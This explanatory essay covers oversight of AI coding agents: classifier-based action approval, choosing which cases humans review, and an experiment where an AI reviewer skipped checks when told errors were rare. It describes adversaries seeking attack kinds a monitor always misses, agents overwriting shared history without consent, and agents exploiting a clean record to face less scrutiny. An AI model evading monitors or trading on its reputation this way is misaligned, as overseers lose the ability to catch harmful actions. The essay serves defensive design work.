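A classifier does not get tired, but it may miss the same kind of attack every time. If each attempt had an independent 7% chance of getting through, five attempts would have about a 30% chance of at least one success. If the classifier instead always misses 7% of the kinds of attack and always catches the rest, repeating a blocked attack achieves nothing, but an adversary who finds a kind it misses can use it at any hour. Adversaries would then search for those kinds of attack rather than for an hour when reviewers are less careful, and an adversary with a copy of the product could do that search beforehand.

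Anthropic's review of the classifier's misses suggests that many are systematic. In most of the misses it examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but wrongly classified the user as having consented. For example, a user who asks an agent to tidy up a proposed code change has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

Users can help here because they know what they meant. Also asking them to approve everything would add little, as the tester experiment showed. The system could instead ask only for the information the classifier lacks, such as whether the user intended to overwrite the shared history.

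The organisation also has to choose which cases people see. Sending them everything that the first stage flags and the second clears would catch more overeager actions, but if 1 in 1,000 actions is harmful, people would review roughly 800 harmless actions for each harmful one. About one in six of the actions that both stages flag would be harmful. People who reviewed only those would see harm often enough to stay suspicious, but they would never see what the first stage missed.

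A classifier can also decide only the requests it is most confident about and leave the rest to the user. Wu, Yang and colleagues, in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, trained a system to predict whether users would let an agent share particular personal data. It predicted 85.1% of decisions correctly. When the researchers kept only its most confident predictions, accuracy rose to 94.4%, but these covered 25.9% of requests. Of every 100 requests, the system would decide about 26, get one or two of those wrong, and leave 74 for the user. If it decided all 100, it would get about 15 wrong.

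The reduction in prompts is modest, and the system predicts what a user would choose rather than what is safe. If it learned from approvals that people gave while tired, it could make the same careless decisions at any time of day.

Stakes may be a better basis for deciding what people review. Anthropic still recommends that people check high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that serve real customers. In Vorwerck (2026), *Running auto mode in production*, an engineer at the software company Gusto describes checking each action by hand when working on live infrastructure. An engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, had built a prototype that approved the routine 90% of actions and sent sensitive ones to a person. Anthropic chose to publish these customer stories, so they show that the arrangement is practical but don't establish that it prevents harm.

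The Nuro engineer also left an agent running from ten at night until five in the morning and found three proposed code changes waiting. Overnight work suits this division because a rested person can review the code before anyone uses it. Commands that act on live systems during the night would take effect before that review, so those are the ones to hold.

### AI reviewers that check less

An AI reviewer does not get tired, but its effort can still vary. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) gave one of Anthropic's models short financial briefs to check. Each brief had nine figures, and the model could look up the source of each one. Its instructions counted a lookup as three minutes of work and a missed error as ten hours, so checking all nine figures was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of briefs contained an error.

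The reviewer mostly checked either everything or nothing. When Lijo said that 2% of briefs contained an error, it checked nothing in three quarters of them. At a stated rate of 10% or more, it checked every figure. Lijo then told the reviewer that the rate was 3% when the true rate was 30%. It looked nothing up in 29 of 40 briefs, and an error got through in 22.5% of the 40. No errors got through when Lijo gave it the true rate. Whenever the reviewer looked up a source that exposed an error, it corrected the figure, so errors got through because of too little checking rather than poor judgement.

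Warning the reviewer that the stated rate was unverified did not help. In 26 of 40 briefs, it noted this and then checked nothing. The experiment tested only one model, which was following the costs in its instructions, and checking financial figures differs from judging commands. But it shows how an AI reviewer's scrutiny can vary with an agent's reputation rather than the time of day. An agent with a long clean record, or one that can influence how the reviewer sees its record, may face less checking when it proposes something harmful.

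Designers can keep an agent's record out of the reviewer's instructions and require a minimum number of checks on every risky action. In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) warn that when developers use AI to oversee AI, people may struggle to verify the oversight. Designers therefore also need to test whether the reviewer carries out the required checks. They can insert the same test case after a short clean record and after a long one, and compare how often the reviewer catches it.
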